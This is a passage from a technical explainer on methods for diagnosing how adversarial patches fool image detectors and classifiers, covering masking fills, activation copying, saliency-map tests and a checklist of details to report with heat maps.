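A flat grey block is unusual in a photograph, so a detector may respond to it in ways that have nothing to do with the patch. *Segment and Complete* (2021) describes one failure in which a defence correctly found the patch and blacked it out, but the detector reported the black block as a TV. In other cases, the mask covered so much of the object that the detector still missed it. An analyst could easily mistake this for proof that the patch hadn't caused the miss.

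Masking causes the same problem with classifiers. Chen and colleagues took an image that a patch had caused a network to classify as "toaster" and masked the region highlighted by the map. The network then predicted "monitor". It returned the correct label, "drumstick", only after they filled the hole with content from an image generator. But a generator can also add new evidence for a person by painting a plausible torso into the hole. Binder and colleagues instead fill the region from a blurred copy of the same image, which keeps the result closer to an ordinary photograph than masking does and adds little new content.

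None of these fillings is neutral, so it's best to use several. In the invented case, scores of 0.78 with grey, 0.75 with blur and 0.80 with noise would be reassuring because they are similar. If grey gave 0.78 and blur gave 0.30, the difference might come from the grey square itself or from how much of the patch survives blurring, so the analyst could not yet conclude much about the map.

### Copying clean activations into the patched run

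Masking can show that a region of the image matters, but not where in the network it has its effect. To find out where, the analyst can overwrite some of the network's internal values with values from another run. The network and the image both stay the same, whereas the retraining test for the corner patch produced a different detector. Researchers who study language models call this method "activation patching", but the name is unrelated to adversarial patches, so "activation copying" is clearer here. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for it, including "causal tracing".

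For a hidden person, the procedure would be:

1. Run the detector on the clean image and save the activations of every layer.
2. Run it on the patched image and record the score of the person's candidate box.
3. Run it on the patched image again, but at one layer replace a chosen group of cells with the saved clean values. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Record the new score, then repeat for other layers and other groups of cells.

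Copying a whole layer is uninformative if each layer feeds only the next, because the clean score always comes back. The useful comparison is between parts of a layer. In another invented example, the clean score is again 0.86 and the patched score 0.10:

| Layer | Clean values copied into the patch's cells | Clean values copied into the rest of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Middle | 0.47 | 0.38 |
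| Late | 0.13 | 0.79 |

At the early layer, the damage is confined to the patch's cells, and repairing them restores the detection. By the late layer, it has spread to the cells over the head and legs, so repairing the patch's cells no longer restores the detection. The signal for "person" is therefore lost somewhere between these layers, and the analyst can test the ones in between. If repairing each group of cells separately did not restore the score at some layer, the effect at that layer would depend on both groups together.

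When the patch is on the person, copying in values from the clean image also restores the part of the person that the patch covered. The analyst can avoid this by using values from the grey-square image, so that any recovery comes only from removing the pattern. Many detectors also pass early feature maps around later layers, so copying values at one layer doesn't remove the patch's influence from those other routes.

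arXiv, the main preprint archive for this field, appears to hold no study that has done this with an object detector and an adversarial patch, though one may exist elsewhere. The robot experiment of Lu and colleagues, who restored clean attention values with the patch in place, comes close for a visual encoder.

For classifiers, Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, copied in the opposite direction. They attacked whole images with faint noise, then moved selected channels of the first layer from the attacked run into the clean run:

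new activations = clean activations in the unselected channels + attacked activations in the selected ones

Coppola and Lee copied attacked values into a clean run of a ResNet-20 trained on small photographs. Replacing three of the 16 channels in the first layer lowered accuracy by 98%, while most other sets of three had little effect. The same channels were also the most critical under two attacks of a different kind. This method tests whether the attacked values are enough to cause the error, whereas copying clean values into the attacked run tests whether repairing them is enough to undo it. Because the experiment covered only the first layer, it can't show where later processing goes wrong.

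*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) uses a design that would suit detectors better. It runs a vision transformer that counts objects on two images, one with objects A and B and one with only A. It then copies the activations at B's location from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and measures how far the output moves between "2" and "1". Replacing object B with a patch would turn this into the experiment described above.

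Comparing the clean and attacked runs without changing either is easier but shows less. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (2021) follows a clean digit and its attacked copy through a small classifier. Their activations stay similar up to the second convolutional layer and then separate. By the fourth, the attacked copy's activations lie among those of images of another digit. This comparison shows where activations differ, but many of the differences may not affect the output.

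CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can mislabel an object when someone writes another word on it. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) identifies the connections behind such errors. In two examples in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), changing the weight of certain attention heads corrected the label. A written word resembles an adversarial patch, but it may work through a different mechanism because CLIP learned the word's meaning in training.

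Copying has its own version of the unfamiliar-image problem. A layer that is half clean and half patched may contain combinations of values that no real image produces. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting models that score text, draws on *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) for the warning that a non-trivial share of large copying effects are spurious for this reason. The library records the mean μ and covariance Σ of each component's activations in ordinary runs and measures how far a copied activation *a* lies from them:

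D = √[(*a* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − μ)]

It flags any activation with D above 2 and treats flagged activations as harmful if they produced at least 10% of the original difference in output. The same check could work for a detector, but the cutoff would need adjusting because D tends to grow with the number of values in *a*.

### Do maps predict where a patch will work?

If a saliency map shows where a detector is sensitive, it might also predict where to put a patch. Testing this requires trying the patch in many places. PatchMap, the dataset behind the hot spots that Kimhi and colleagues reported, looks ideal for this. They set out to paste ten existing patches, each at three sizes, at every second pixel across 50,000 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-50 classifier as the target.

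Kimhi and colleagues ran about 110 million predictions, or 0.6% of the roughly 19 billion that the full sweep would need. Placements that fall partly outside the frame account for only a small part of the gap, so the sweep is much less exhaustive than its description suggests. The smallest "plate" patch, 10 pixels wide and covering 0.2% of the image, caused an error in at least one position in 69% of the images. With thousands of positions to try, even a plain square might cause errors in some images, but they report no such control.

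They didn't compare these positions with a saliency map of the attacked classifier either. They chose positions using a separate segmentation network, which gives each pixel a probability of belonging to some object rather than the background, and put the patch where it covered the most object probability. For the largest "plate" patch, this raised the success rate on ResNet-50 from 39% at random positions to 46%. The average gain over the four ordinary classifiers was 6.5 points, slightly below the 8 points they claim in the text.

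Object probabilities above 0.2 correlated with the loss of confidence, but much of the object's area was not among the most harmful places for a patch. Some of the correlation may arise simply because the patch covers the object.

A direct test could reuse the same images. One could compute a Grad-CAM or HiResCAM map for each clean image, slide the patch and then a grey square across the image, and subtract the grey square's effect from the patch's at each position. This would show whether the patch's additional effect is larger where the map's values are higher. It might not be, because the map marks evidence already in the clean image, and a patch can add new evidence.

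Evidence from a different kind of explanation is more encouraging for detectors. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) looks for minimal sets of pixels that are enough on their own to produce a detection. These pixels often lie outside the object's box, and changing the outside ones often made the box disappear in one-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors, so the explanation did predict where a change would work. But these attacks altered selected pixels as inconspicuously as possible, so the result may not apply to a vivid patch confined to one area.

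### What to state alongside a heat map

Several of the published maps are hard to evaluate because basic details are missing, such as the class score in the T-shirt study or the saliency method in the traffic-cone study. A reader needs at least the following:

- the model: which detector and weights produced the map, and whether the patch attacked that same detector
- the layer: its name and the size of its grid
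- the score: which candidate box, which of its scores, and the value of that score with and without the patch
- the sign: whether the map keeps negative values, and whether the colours are scaled separately for each image
- the controls: a harmless patch in the same place, random masks of equal size, more than one filling, and a map from the detector with random weights
- the sample of images: how many there were, how the researchers chose them, how many attacks failed, and the spread of any summary figure such as heat share
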